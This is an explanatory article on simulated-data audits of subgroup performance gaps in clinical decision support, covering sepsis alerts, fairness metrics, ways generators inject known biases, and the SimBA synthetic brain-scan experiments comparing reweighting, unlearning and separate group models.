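# Simulated-data audits of subgroup performance gaps in clinical decision support, and tests of bias mitigation

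## What a simulated audit of clinical decision support is

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians a risk score, alert, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. It can work less well for some groups of patients than for others, and researchers who find such a gap in hospital records can rarely tell what caused it. Some therefore run simulated audits, in which they create artificial patients, add a difference between groups whose type and size they know, and test how well a model, an audit method or a proposed fix handles it.

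Sepsis alerts are a typical example of the software. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, offers a model that scores adults in the emergency department or in a hospital bed from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals used the model's second version by August 2025. They tested that version on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems. When they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

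In the other 40% of cases, the nurse gets no alert and may still recognize the sepsis, but perhaps later. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, cite an estimate that survival in septic shock, the gravest form, falls by about 7.6% with each hour before effective antibiotics. A subgroup performance gap is a difference in a model's accuracy or error rates between groups of patients. If an alert misses 20% of cases in one group and 40% in another, septic patients in the second group are twice as likely to get no warning. Nobody at the bedside would notice, because the pattern appears only when someone counts misses over many patients.

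### A gap that came from the label

The best-known case used real patient data rather than simulation. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. It used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from one academic hospital. The model did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the program automatically, and at that score Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients were also sicker at that score by measures of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.

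The problem was the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The developers wanted to find patients with great health needs, and they used medical costs in the coming year as a proxy for need. But Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted costs correctly would underestimate Black patients' health needs. The model did predict costs correctly. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so checking the predictions against the label would have revealed little wrong.

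Obermeyer and colleagues then used the same hospital's data to train new models on different labels. The models were about equally good at placing costly and sick patients at the top of the ranking, but the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% when the label was cost to 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health.

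### Measuring a gap

Suppose that a sepsis alert runs on 1,000 patients in each of two groups, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis, flagged | 80 | 30 |
| With sepsis, missed | 20 | 20 |
| Without sepsis, flagged | 90 | 57 |
| Without sepsis, not flagged | 810 | 893 |

The true positive rate (TPR), which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. It is 80% in group A (80 of 100) and 60% in group B (30 of 50). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. It is 10% in group A and 6% in group B. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in TPR and FPR, which here is the TPR difference of 20 percentage points.

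The gap reverses when measured by accuracy. The alert is correct for 89% of patients in group A and 92% in group B, even though it misses two in five sepsis cases in group B. Most patients don't have sepsis, so accuracy depends mainly on them. The same reversal occurs with real patients. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed was accurate for 79% of Black patients and 75% of White patients, but its TPR was 54% for Black patients and 65% for White patients.

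The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of patients flagged. In the table it is 17% minus 8.7%, or 8.3 points. It is a poor guide here because sepsis is twice as common in group A, so even a perfect alert would flag 10% of group A and 5% of group B. A hospital could also close the gap by flagging another 83 healthy people in group B, without catching any more cases of sepsis. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised both objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they proposed equalized odds as an alternative. A more recent review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, accepts demographic parity only with caution and only where risk does not differ between the groups.

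Unlike these figures, the AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers usually compute it within each group, which can hide a difference between groups. If every score in group B fell by 10 points, the group's AUC would stay the same because the order of its patients would not change, yet fewer of them would reach the threshold. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) therefore adds a cross-group version that compares sick patients in one group with healthy patients in the other. The fairness audit by Wong and colleagues gave the AUC and the spread of scores for each group and found no disproportionate difference by age, sex, race or ethnicity. That is reassuring about ranking, but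 it does not rule out a TPR difference at the alert threshold.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. In each group, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 20% should have sepsis. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for cost but poorly calibrated for health.

Calibration and equalized odds conflict when a condition is more common in one group. If group B has the same error rates as group A, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, the alert flags 40 group B patients with sepsis and 95 without. An alert then means a 30% chance of sepsis in group B, compared with 47% in group A. An auditor has to judge which difference matters for the decision at hand. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues give priority to missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms.

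### Mitigation methods

A mitigation method is a change to the training data, the training procedure or the model's outputs meant to shrink a subgroup performance gap.

Reweighting assigns weights to the training examples before training to remove the association between group and outcome. The table has 150 sepsis cases among 2,000 patients, so if sepsis were unrelated to group, each group would have 75. Each case in group A gets a weight of 75/100, or 0.75, each case in group B gets 75/50, or 1.5, and patients without sepsis get weights close to 1. This makes sense if the difference in recorded sepsis is an artifact. If group B really has less sepsis, the model learns from data that misstate how common sepsis is in each group. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, describe a model of postpartum depression in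 which reweighting cut the TPR difference between racial groups from 19 points to 2.

Adversarial training is applied while the model learns. A second network learns to predict the patient's group from the model's internal features, and the training procedure penalizes the model whenever that network succeeds. This is meant to remove information about group from the model while keeping information about disease. Two of the twelve studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed tried methods of this kind, and other methods did better in both.

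After training, a hospital can keep the model unchanged and use group-specific thresholds, a different cut-off on the risk score for each group. Lowering the cut-off for group B until the alert catches 40 of the 50 cases would raise its TPR to 80%. The FPR would also rise, by an amount that depends on how well the score separates sick from healthy patients in that group. Matching both rates at once is harder. Hardt and colleagues plot TPR against FPR over all possible cut-offs, with one curve per group, and fixed cut-offs give equal rates only where the curves meet. If the curves do not meet at a useful point, the method assigns some patients to one of two cut-offs at random. Even then, the alert performs no better for either group than it does for the group in which the score works worst, so part of the equality may come from making the alert worse for the other group.

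*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of bias mitigation methods. Most reported that their method reduced bias, but none tested it in a real clinical setting. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (Stanley, Souza and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for medical images, when a method narrows a performance gap in real data, nobody knows whether it corrected the true source of the gap.

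### What hospital records leave open

One reason is that the true outcome is uncertain. Many models, including sepsis models according to Chang and colleagues, learn from data that count untested patients as not having the disease. Suppose that 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, that doctors test 90 of them in one group and 60 in the other, and that a model flags exactly those whom the doctors tested. The model's TPR measured against the records is 100% in both groups, but its true TPR is 90% in one and 60% in the other, so the audit misses a gap of 30 percentage points. This is an example of label bias, in which recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different way, for one group. The evaluation of the Epic model has the same limitation because it counts sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics.

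Even among tested patients, the definition of sepsis is debatable. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of visits, depending on the definition. Under all three, the AUC was 0.03 to 0.05 higher for Black patients than for White patients. The direction of the gap was the same in this case, but its size varied, so an auditor has to choose a definition before measuring it.

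Missing input data cause a similar problem. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) gives the example of a model that ranks emergency patients for beds and uses past heart failure as an input. If the diagnosis is recorded only in another hospital's system, the model receives the same blank as for a patient who never had heart failure, and the risk score is too low. Poorer patients more often get their care at several institutions, so this error is more likely to affect them. With sepsis, a low score may reflect only a lack of tests, and *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how the score could then reassure the clinician into delaying those tests further.

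Then there are proxy features, inputs that carry information about group membership although membership itself is not an input. Hardt and colleagues proved that two very different uses of such information can produce identical audit data. They wrote about loans, but the construction carries over to a ward:

- In one world, the disease is more common in one group for reasons that no measurement captures. A blood test *x* reads higher in sick patients and otherwise behaves the same in both groups. The best score is *a* + *x*, where *a* is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, so the model adds points for membership or for a proxy of it.
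- In the other world, a single measurement drives the risk directly, say kidney function, and it happens to differ between the groups. The best score is that measurement alone.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the log-odds of disease equal twice the score in both worlds, and each group's scores have the same distribution in both. Outcome, group and score therefore have the same joint distribution, so an audit that uses only those three can't tell the two worlds apart, even though many people would call the first score profiling and the second sound medicine. Access to the inputs helps little unless the auditor assumes something about what causes what.

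Obermeyer and colleagues could audit the model more thoroughly than most because they had its inputs, label and scores, as well as a separate set of health measurements. Outside auditors rarely have all of these.

### What a simulated audit can test

In a simulation, the experimenter decides in advance who is ill, whose illness goes unrecorded, and which inputs differ by group. An injected bias is a group difference of known kind and size that the experimenter adds to the data. The experimenter can also generate the same patients with and without this bias. Stanley and colleagues did this with synthetic brain scans, so they could attribute any additional performance gap to the bias they had added.

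Simulated audits are less realistic than audits of real clinical data. Stanley and colleagues do not intend their simulated bias to reproduce any actual social group, and Roy and colleagues state that their results provide no evidence about disparity in any clinical population. A simulation also omits any cause that nobody thought to program, however important it may be in a hospital.

Simulated audits also differ in what they test, so the same number can mean opposite things. A measured gap of zero is a good result when the audit tests a model, but if the experimenter injected a gap to test the audit procedure, it means the procedure has failed.

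When an audit tests a model, the experimenter runs simulated patients through it and compares its errors. Tests of language models often use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same simulated patient that differ only in the injected feature or the stated demographic. A difference in the answers describes how that model behaves on those cases. Whether the difference would recur on a ward depends on how closely the cases resemble real patients and how clinicians use the answers.

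To test an audit procedure, an experimenter checks whether it finds a gap already known to be in the data. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no gap for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The result is identical in each case, but an experimenter who knows the data contain a gap can tell these explanations apart. The risk model used in such a test can be crude, as long as its errors differ between groups in the intended way.

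To test a mitigation method, the experimenter trains a model on data with an injected bias, applies the method and measures how much of the gap remains. Ideally, the experimenter measures the gap against the true outcomes and compares it with the gap in a model trained on the same patients without the bias. A good result shows that the method can correct that bias at that strength, but it may not carry over to a gap with another cause. For instance, reweighting can remove an association between group and recorded sepsis, but it cannot recover cases that nobody tested for.

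## How a difference between patient groups is built into simulated data

Most generators of simulated patients contain an outcome model, a formula that turns a patient's features into a probability of disease. The usual choice is a logistic model, which works with log-odds: the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. With one feature *x* and a group indicator *g*, equal to 0 in group A and 1 in group B, the formula is

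log-odds of disease = α + β*x* + γ*g*

The experimenter picks the three constants, computes each patient's probability of disease and draws the outcome at random with that probability. The constant α sets how common the disease is, and β sets how strongly the feature predicts it. The group term γ makes disease more or less likely in group B among patients with the same *x*. Its effect depends on the starting risk. A γ of 0.75 raises a risk of 5% to 10%, and a risk of 50% to 68%.

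A simulation can also add the group term to the risk score instead of the disease. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) compute each patient's true risk from eight features, with no group term, and then shift the score. The groups therefore do not differ in illness, and the whole difference between them is model error. At the largest setting, the score's log-odds rise by 0.2 for members of one group, by 0.1 for members of another, and by a further 0.2 for patients in both. A patient in both groups with a true risk of 38% gets a score of 50%.

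Other generators work in the opposite direction. They first label each patient sick or well, then draw the features from one distribution for sick patients and another for well ones. The two approaches often describe the same patients, as the worked example below shows.

### The settings

**Sample size** is the number of patients drawn from each group. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) simulated 100,000 patients in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) used populations of one million with three overlapping groups, and compared settings with moderately sized groups, one small group, and three small groups. A difference in size creates a performance gap on average only when the groups also differ in some other way, because training then favors the pattern in the larger group. If the groups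 are otherwise alike, a model that fits the majority fits the minority equally well, although the minority's error rates are harder to estimate.

**Disease prevalence** changes with γ or, in a generator that draws illness first, with the share of sick patients in each group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of chest X-ray data with a higher share of positive cases among men than women. Physiology or past unequal care could explain this difference. The equation is the same either way, but the consequences differ. According to *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a model that learns an unfair difference in prevalence will over- or underdiagnose when a hospital uses it on a patient population without that difference.

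**A shift in a measurement** changes the reading but not the patient's true state: recorded *x* = true *x* − *b* × *g*, usually with some random noise. The general-purpose generator in *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) has a parameter of this kind. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are a real example. Roy and colleagues cite a study at two large hospitals in which Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite an acceptable reading three times as often as White patients.

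**The strength of the signal** is the distance between the averages of sick and well patients on a feature. To weaken it in group B, the experimenter moves the sick patients' average closer to the well patients' average, which stays fixed. The signal can also be stronger in one group. If doctors diagnose that group later, as in another of the chest X-ray examples, its recorded cases look more severe.

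**The relation between features and outcome** differs between groups when the formula includes a product term, δ × *g* × *x*. The same feature then predicts disease more weakly in one group, or in the opposite direction. In one setting, Chang and colleagues give both groups identical features but different probabilities of disease given those features. They compare this to heart attacks, whose symptoms can differ between women and men. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* draws all well patients from one distribution of two features but places the sick patients of each group in a different region. There are 100 majority patients for every minority patient, so a model mostly learns where the sick majority patients lie. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses a separate generator for each causal setting and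 draws 70,000 patients from each. It then fits models without the group, with the group as an input, and separately for each group, to show whether adding group information is enough to help.

**Missing data** come last in the process: the generator creates complete patients and then deletes values. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* deletes half the values of the second feature under one of three rules:

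- Where the minority has limited access to care, half of its values go missing at random.
- Where guidelines decide whom to test, half the values go missing among patients whose first feature is above 0.5.
- Where clinicians decide according to the result they expect, half the values go missing among patients whose second feature is itself above 0.5.

Only the rule about access mentions the group. The other two still affect the groups unequally, because illness shows in different features in each.

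The same paper proves that filling in missing values with the average of the patient's own group can produce a larger error than using the average of all patients, even though the group average seems fairer. Suppose that clinicians measure a marker mostly in patients who look ill. The recorded values average 1.6 in group B and 1.0 among all patients, and group B's missing values would have averaged 0.8. The group average is then 0.8 too high for the missing values, and the overall average is only 0.2 too high. An analyst cannot tell from the recorded data which average is closer, because the missing values are unknown.

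Simulations add **wrong labels** through a rule that changes outcomes after the generator has drawn them. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), positive cases in the disadvantaged group become negative with a chosen probability, and 10% of all labels also flip at random. Chang and colleagues instead simulate the decision to test. Clinicians test every patient whose risk exceeds a threshold, which can differ by group, and a small random share of the rest. Untested patients are labeled healthy. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a technical cause, in which a language model extracts labels from radiology reports and label quality varies with the report's language.

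Treatment can distort outcomes too, even when every record is correct. In Neher and Wolfson's generator, treatment cuts the risk of the outcome by 90%, and one group is more likely to receive it. Among patients with an untreated risk of 38%, those in the less-treated group receive treatment 38% of the time, and those in the other group 75% of the time. The outcome occurs in about 25% of these patients in the less-treated group and 12% in the more-treated group. A model that predicted the untreated risk correctly for everyone would appear to overestimate risk, most of all in the more-treated group.

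**Proxy features** are columns that the generator fills in partly from group membership. *Bias on Demand* includes a proxy that depends on both a person's group and their resources. In the lending example, this proxy is a city zone, and the experimenter can delete income from the training data so that the model has to rely on the zone. Roy and colleagues raise the disadvantaged group's values in the proxy columns after setting the outcomes, which makes those columns misleading. In simulated brain scans, a slight deformation of one region can serve as the proxy.

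### One gap with two causes

Suppose a blood marker in group A is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in sick patients, written N(2,1), and N(0,1) in well patients. An alert fires when the marker exceeds 1.0. This cut-off is one standard deviation below the sick patients' mean and one above the well patients' mean, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 84.1% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 15.9%.

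If 10% of patients are sick, these two distributions give exactly the logistic model from the start of this section, with α at about −4.2 and β at 2. Group B can depart from it in at least two ways:

- **Case 1: a low reading.** Every marker in group B reads 0.5 too low, perhaps because of the device. Sick patients follow N(1.5,1) and well patients N(−0.5,1). In the logistic model, γ becomes 1 and β stays at 2.
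- **Case 2: a weak signal.** Only the sick patients in group B have lower markers. They follow N(1.5,1), and well patients follow N(0,1) as in group A. In the logistic model, β falls to 1.5 for group B, and the constant changes too.

| | TPR at cut-off 1.0 | FPR at cut-off 1.0 | TPR at cut-off 0.5 | FPR at cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, Case 1 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Group B, Case 2 | 69.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 30.9% |

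In both cases, the alert misses 31% of sick patients in group B and 16% in group A at the common cut-off. An auditor who compared only the TPR would find the same 15-point gap and might try the same repair, a cut-off of 0.5 for group B.

When the device reads low for group B, a marker reading of 1.0 means a 10% risk in group A but a 23% risk in group B. The new cut-off cancels the device's error completely, so both rates for group B return to those of group A.

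With the weak signal, the new cut-off restores the TPR but doubles the FPR. The equalized-odds gap is still 15 points, but it now comes from false alarms. Among 1,000 sick and 9,000 well patients in group B, the alert catches 150 more cases and raises about 1,350 more false alarms. A hospital may well accept that for sepsis. But no cut-off can give group B both of group A's rates, because the marker separates sick from well less clearly in group B. Matching both rates would require a better marker for that group. On a plot of TPR against FPR, like those in Hardt and colleagues, the two groups' curves meet only at the ends, where the alert flags everyone or no one.

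The FPR and the AUC can distinguish these two cases. Group B's AUC is 0.92 with the low reading, the same as group A's, and 0.86 with the weak signal. Neher and Wolfson found the same pattern in their simulations. When they shifted the scores of all patients in a group, the group's AUC stayed within half a percent of the reference group's, but when they raised the scores of only well patients, it fell by as much as 14%. However, both checks depend on correct labels, and a real group can have both a low reading and a weak signal.

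Repairs that suit only one cause of a gap between groups are also a problem outside medicine. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, used the *Bias on Demand* generator to compare five ways of deciding on loans. One ranked well on these gaps when the labels were biased, but worst when the bias was in how applicants' resources were measured.

### Cases that the labels hide

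In Case 3, group B has the same markers as group A, with 1,000 sick patients and 9,000 healthy ones. The records list 200 of the sick patients, chosen at random, as healthy.

The alert flags 84.1% of the 800 recorded cases, so the measured TPR does not change. Of the 9,200 patients recorded as disease-free, the alert flags 1,428 who are truly well and 168 who are undiagnosed, which gives a measured FPR of 17.3%. If group A's records are correct, the audit finds an equalized-odds gap of about 1.5 points, and the 200 undiagnosed patients have almost no other effect on the measured error rates. This small gap is also misleading, because the audit counts the 168 undiagnosed patients as false alarms even though the alert was right to flag them. Someone trying to close the gap might raise the cut-off for group B, and the alert would then miss more of that group's sick patients.

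This result depends on choosing the unrecorded patients at random, but doctors are more likely to overlook mild cases. If the 200 unrecorded patients are instead those with the lowest marker values, all 800 recorded cases lie above the cut-off, and the measured TPR in group B is 100%. The alert then seems to work better for the group with more missed diagnoses, although its true TPR is still 84.1% in both groups.

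So far the alert has been fixed, but wrong labels can also harm a model trained on them. Whether they produce a performance gap depends on the other settings. Chang and colleagues proved that if the groups have the same features and the same risk given those features, undertesting one group creates no gap in ranking. The model cannot tell the groups apart, so it applies what it learned from the wrong labels to both. For label bias to cause a gap, the experimenter therefore has to add another difference between the groups, for example in their features. Even then, a gap may depend on which group is undertested. In a simplified case where the features perfectly separate sick patients from well ones, Chang and colleagues showed that undertesting the lower-risk group still creates no gap.

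Wrong labels can also look the same as a real difference in disease. *Bias on Demand* has one parameter that lowers a group's true outcomes and another that lowers only its recorded outcomes. *ProbLog4Fairness* notes that the two have mathematically equivalent effects on the label, and merges them. An analyst with only the recorded data cannot tell which one the experimenter used. But the generator also keeps the true outcomes, and Lee and colleagues compute all their fairness measures from them.

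### Choices that decide realism

Researchers can take effect sizes from data or assume them. Ahmed (2026), in *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records*, assumes them and states that they are not epidemiological estimates. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, start from summary statistics of a data set related to glaucoma treatment, then add their own distortions, each matched to a mitigation method.

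In *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data*, Draghi, Wang and colleagues (2024) fit a Bayesian network, a model of how each variable depends on others, to 499,344 synthetic patient records that closely resemble British primary care data. The records have 21 variables, including smoking, blood pressure and stroke. Draghi and colleagues then change the network's probabilities so that a chosen group makes up a set percentage of the patients. This preserves many relations between variables that a hand-written formula would leave out, but it also preserves any bias already in the source records, so the experimenter no longer knows every group difference in the data.

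In all of these studies, the size of the injected bias is an assumption, even when the features come from data. Estimating it requires comparing the flawed measurement with a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for medical costs, and an experimenter could lower a simulated cost label by the difference they found. Without such an estimate, it makes sense to vary the size. Neher and Wolfson use four levels, from none to large, and Lee and colleagues use three levels for each of six parameters.

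The experimenter also has to choose whether to add biases one at a time or together. When they are added one at a time, any additional gap has a known cause. Ahmed combines three biases. The protected group makes up about 23% of patients, has a slightly weaker signal and has more missing data. This is closer to real hospital data, but any of the three could cause a poor result for the group.

Biases can also hide each other. For example, the low reading of Case 1 can be combined with records that omit the 200 sick patients with the lowest markers. The alert's true TPR in group B is 69.1%, but it misses all the unrecorded patients, so the measured TPR is 86.4%, higher than in group A. The measured FPR is 6.5%, lower than in group A. On both measures the alert looks better for the group it serves worse, a result that tests with one bias at a time would never produce.

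Finally, a simulation can make attributes such as income, race and insurance independent or correlated. Neher and Wolfson draw two hidden normal variables for each patient, one per group, and place the patient in a group when its variable is above zero. They set the correlation between the variables to 0, 0.3 or 0.7. Each group always contains half of the patients, but the share who belong to both rises from 25% with no correlation to 37% at 0.7. Roy and colleagues derive income, education and insurance from a single socioeconomic factor, so these attributes vary together.

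Correlation between patient attributes changes what an audit finds. Suppose an experimenter injects a TPR gap of 20 points along one attribute but none along a second, and the disease is equally common in all groups. If the attributes are independent, an audit of the second attribute should find no gap. At a correlation of 0.7, it should find a gap of about 10 points, because the group with the injected bias includes three quarters of the patients in one of the second attribute's groups and one quarter in the other. Independent attributes make it easy to check whether an audit has found the right cause, but attributes are rarely independent in real hospitals, so an audit that passes only that test may still attribute a gap to the wrong attribute.

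## Synthetic brain scans with a known source of bias

Differences between groups are harder to identify in brain scans than in a table of patient data, where an experimenter can list every column that differs. A neural network can use any pattern among a scan's millions of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), including patterns nobody has noticed. Stanley and colleagues therefore used their generator, SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images), to make artificial scans in which they controlled how the groups differed. The scans are T1-weighted magnetic resonance images, a common type for looking at brain anatomy. The researchers trained a network on them to tell diseased brains from healthy ones, measured the performance gap between two groups, and tried three mitigation methods.

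### How SimBA makes a brain

Every scan starts from the same template, an average brain of about 5.7 million voxels, each one cubic millimeter. To measure how real brains differ from it, Stanley and colleagues aligned 50 real scans with the template and recorded the deformation each alignment required. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these deformations vary. Sampling randomly along those directions gives a new deformation, which is applied to the template to produce a plausible-looking brain that is not any real person's.

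SimBA combines up to three deformations in each scan:

- **The subject effect** changes the shape of the whole brain and makes each simulated person distinct.
- **The disease effect** changes the left insular cortex, a region folded deep inside the side of the brain. It determines whether the scan belongs to the disease class.
- **The bias effect** changes one other small region and marks the scan as belonging to the "bias group".

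The data set has 2,002 simulated subjects, 1,000 with the disease and 1,002 without it. The bias effect appears in 70% of the disease class and 30% of the non-disease class. About half of all subjects therefore belong to the bias group, and 70% of them have the disease, compared with 30% of the others. The bias effect is not part of the disease but helps predict it, so it is what researchers call a shortcut. A network that ignored the insula and classified only the brains with the bias effect as diseased would be right 70% of the time.

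### Three versions of every subject

Stanley and colleagues generated three versions of the full data set. One has no bias effect. In the "near" version, the effect is in the left putamen, next to the insula, and in the "far" version it is in the right postcentral gyrus, in the other hemisphere. The subjects and their disease effects are identical in all three, so any two versions of a subject form a counterfactual pair. Subjects in the no-bias version keep their group labels, although nothing in their scans marks the group.

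Stanley and colleagues also trained the same design of convolutional network, a standard type for images, from the same five random starting points on each version. They split the subjects the same way each time, with half for training, a quarter for deciding when to stop, and a quarter for testing. A given run on the near data therefore differs from the matching run on the no-bias data only because of the bias effect.

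Even without a bias effect, a small gap can arise if, say, the disease happens to be milder in one group. Stanley and colleagues limited this by giving both groups similar distributions of subject and disease effects. What remained was a TPR 1.0 point lower in the bias group and an FPR 1.1 points lower. They subtracted this remainder from later results:

relative TPR gap = TPR gap with the bias effect − TPR gap without it

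The relative FPR gap is calculated the same way. This subtraction is impossible with hospital data because nobody has a second scan of the same patient without the attribute.

A generative model can try to produce the missing scan, but checking its output is difficult. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, used slices from 2,002 SimBA subjects to test two such models, MACAW and HVAE. Each model had to add a known local effect to a slice. If *z* is the correct change to the image and *z̃* is the change that the model made, then

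effectiveness *E* = (*z̃* · *z*) / ‖*z*‖²

amplification *A* = √(‖*z̃*‖² − *E*²‖*z*‖²)

Effectiveness is 1 when the model adds exactly the right amount of the intended change. Amplification measures everything else the model changed, and should be 0. HVAE did better than MACAW when their images were compared with the true pairs. HVAE's effectiveness was mostly close to 1, while MACAW's varied more and MACAW also altered other parts of the brain. The usual check, which uses a separate classifier to detect the effect, favored MACAW instead. The classifier detected the effect in 98.0% of MACAW's images and 83.9% of HVAE's.

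### The gap that the bias effect caused

The averages over the five runs, before any mitigation, were:

| | TPR, bias group | TPR, other group | FPR, bias group | FPR, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias effect | 85.4% | 86.5% | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| Near | 93.9% | 73.5% | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Far | 89.6% | 73.2% | 19.4% | 8.6% |

Stanley and colleagues report relative gaps of 22.1 points in TPR and 20.3 in FPR for the near version, and 17.4 and 11.9 for the far version. (The rates in the table give slightly smaller near gaps, 21.4 and 20.2 points.)

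In the near version, the network missed 26% of sick subjects outside the bias group, compared with 14% without the bias effect. Healthy subjects in the bias group had more false alarms, with their risk rising from 15% to 27%.

An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed all of this and preferred the network that relied on the shortcut. Accuracy rose from 84.8% without the bias effect to 87.7% with the near effect, and it differed between the two groups by only about one point. The shortcut improved accuracy because the test scans had the same 70/30 split as the training scans.

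Both rates rose in the bias group and fell in the other group. The same pattern appears when a cut-off is too low for one group and too high for the other, as with the faulty device in Case 1 of the worked example. Group-specific thresholds might therefore have closed much of the gap, but Stanley and colleagues did not test them.

They suggest that the network used the shortcut less when the bias effect was far from the disease. The smaller gaps fit that explanation, but the evidence is weak. The experiment has only one region at each distance, so the difference could come from another property of the putamen or the postcentral gyrus. The far FPR gap also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The standard deviations reflect only the random starting points, because all five runs used the same test scans. Only around 70 of those scans show sick subjects outside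 the bias group, so each one changes the TPR for subjects outside the group by about 1.4 points.

Saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each voxel affects the network's output, support the shortcut explanation. Without mitigation, the maps highlighted both the insula and the region with the bias effect.

### Reweighting, unlearning and separate models

The next table shows the TPR and FPR gaps, in that order, after each method, in percentage points. A positive number means the rate is higher in the bias group. No baseline is subtracted, so these are the gaps patients would experience.

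| | No bias effect | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | −1.0 / −1.1 | 20.4 / 19.1 | 16.3 / 10.8 |
| Reweighting | −0.8 / −1.2 | −0.4 / −1.9 | −1.6 / −1.5 |
| Unlearning | −1.5 / −1.9 | 11.2 / 14.4 | 3.6 / 2.5 |
| Separate group models | 22.9 / 18.7 | 20.6 / 17.2 | 19.7 / 17.2 |

**Reweighting** brought every relative gap to within one point of zero. With this split, sick subjects in the bias group and healthy subjects outside it each get a weight of about 0.71, and the two rarer combinations get about 1.67. In the weighted data, half of each group is sick, so using the bias effect no longer helps the network predict the disease.

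The network then behaved almost exactly like one trained on data without a bias effect. For every 1,000 sick subjects in each group, it would miss about 153 instead of 265 outside the bias group, and 157 instead of 61 within it. The bias group lost its lower miss rate, but that rate had come with many false alarms.

Reweighting lowered accuracy in the near version from 87.7% to 84.3% because the network lost a cue that worked only when the test data had the same association between group and disease as the training data. At a hospital where half of each group is sick, the untreated network would be about 83.2% accurate and the reweighted one 84.6%, assuming error rates within each group stayed the same. If the association were real and stable, the untreated network would remain more accurate, and a hospital would have to decide whether the extra accuracy justified missing many more cases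 in one group.

The conditions were close to ideal for reweighting because there was one source of bias, it matched the group used to compute the weights, and every group label was correct. Reweighting has failed in some real data sets, and Stanley and colleagues suggest that it may have succeeded in others because the chosen groups happened to match the main source of bias. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), which used chest X-rays among other data, reports that reweighting works better when the groups combine the attribute with the outcome, as they do here.

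**Unlearning** is a form of adversarial training. Stanley and colleagues applied it to a network already trained to predict the disease, with a second output layer to predict the group. Five passes through the data were enough to reduce that layer's accuracy to chance.

Yet the near version still had relative gaps of 12.2 points in TPR and 15.5 in FPR, compared with 4.6 and 3.6 in the far version. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the features for the bias and the disease may be too similar to separate completely, which would also fit the better result in the far version.

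The published rates also show that chance-level prediction of the group is weak evidence that a network has forgotten it. After unlearning, the near network flagged about 73% of the bias group and 33% of the other group. Someone who saw only its diagnoses could therefore guess the group correctly about 70% of the time. The features must still have contained information about the group, even though the output layer trained to predict the group could no longer do so.

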